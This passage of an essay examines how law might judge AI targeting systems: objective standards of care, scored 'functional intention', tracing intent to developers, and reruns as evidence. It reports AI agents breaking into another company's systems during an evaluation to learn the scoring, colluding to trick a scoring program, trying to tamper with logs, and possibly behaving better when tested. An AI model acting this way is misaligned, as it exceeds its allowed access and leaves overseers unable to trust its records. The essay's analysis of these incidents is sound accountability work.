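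In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to establish why a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI initially said the agents wanted to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. This correction is useful because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that were after something else.

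*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that AI agents worked together for days to trick the scoring program and tried to tamper with logs. Investigators therefore have to check whether AI agents altered their own records, whereas investigators of an air strike assume that the aircraft did not edit its flight recorder. They also have to compare what the agents wrote with independent records of what the agents did.

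### Standards of care or measured intention

In 2024 the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and proposed judging them by objective standards of care. A court would then ask whether the choice of bomb was reasonable given the information available, and would not need to establish any purpose. The agent with λ = 0 would clearly fail this test, and the agent with λ = 1 would probably fail it too if the small bomb was a feasible alternative.

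Ashton points out that nobody has settled whether an objective standard should compare an algorithm with a reasonable person or with a reasonable algorithm. If targeting software became far better than people at recognising ambulances, a mistake that would be excusable for a pilot might not be excusable for the software.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring functional intention instead. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), persistence over time and coherence, and average the scores. A system with scores of 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3 would average 3.0 and fall in the second-highest of five levels. They recommend closer human supervision at higher levels. Designers could also lower a system's level, for example by limiting its memory.

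The paper presents this as a proposal that nobody has yet validated, and acknowledges that systems might behave differently under evaluation. A more basic problem for targeting is that the score measures how strongly a system pursues goals, not which goals it pursues. The terror agent and the agent with λ = 1 would get the same score if their planning were equally good. A simple program that picks between two bombs would score low but could approve an attack with 12 expected deaths.

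*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses a system's apparent purposes only as evidence about people. It proposes that courts treat the system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safety design as a stand-in for the standard of care. Courts would then trace each of these to the developers, deployers and users who shaped it, without treating the software as a legal person.

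Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, goes further and argues that the relevant intentions are all human, because a person sets the objective of every machine-learning system before it learns anything. The depot agent supports this view, since somebody chose λ = 1 and a court can ask who and why. The CoinRun agent is a problem for it, because the designers rewarded the agent for getting the coin and it learned to run to the end of the level. Hilbert could reply that people also chose the training levels, where the coin was always at the end. That is a good reason to hold them responsible for the result, but a court that read only the stated objective would still be wrong about what the agent was pursuing.

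The law should rely mainly on objective standards, because they apply whether a system harms civilians through carelessness, indifference or malice. The State's duties to verify targets and take precautions are already objective. Purpose still matters for the crime of attacking civilians and for the ban on terrorising them. In those cases, evidence that a system aimed to kill civilians would be a reason to investigate whether its designers or users intended it to.

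### Are machines easier to judge than soldiers?

An investigator with a copy of a targeting program can rerun an attack thousands of times with the civilians removed to see whether the program would still fire. Nobody could run that test on Galić's snipers, who fired on water queues in Sarajevo. Ashton considers this a large advantage of algorithms over people, since investigators can also inspect a program to find the probability it assigned to a result. Laboratory tests could measure how often a program errs under the conditions of the actual strike, whereas the judges in the Gotovina case had to guess how far shots aimed at lawful targets might stray.

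The number of runs matters because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model picks the large bomb in 12 of 20 runs with residents present and in 8 of 20 with the block empty. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a difference between 600 and 400 out of 1,000 almost certainly would not be.

Reruns have weaknesses too. A model might recognise an artificial scenario and behave better than it did in the field. As the explosives example shows, a change meant to alter one fact may also alter how the model understands the request. A strike often involves several programs and people, so rerunning one model will not reproduce what an officer did with its recommendation.

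The most serious problem is that the company under investigation holds the evidence. METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents took three people a total of six days on the company's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the report's opening. OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, preferably through independent researchers.

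Armed forces would be at least as reluctant to open their systems as they are to release target folders, and the company that built the software might also have reasons to withhold information. Soldiers can testify against their commanders, and a former officer may do so years later, but only someone with a copy of a model can test it. If the developer has since retrained the model, or nobody saved the sensor data and instructions it received for the strike, an investigator cannot reproduce what the system did.
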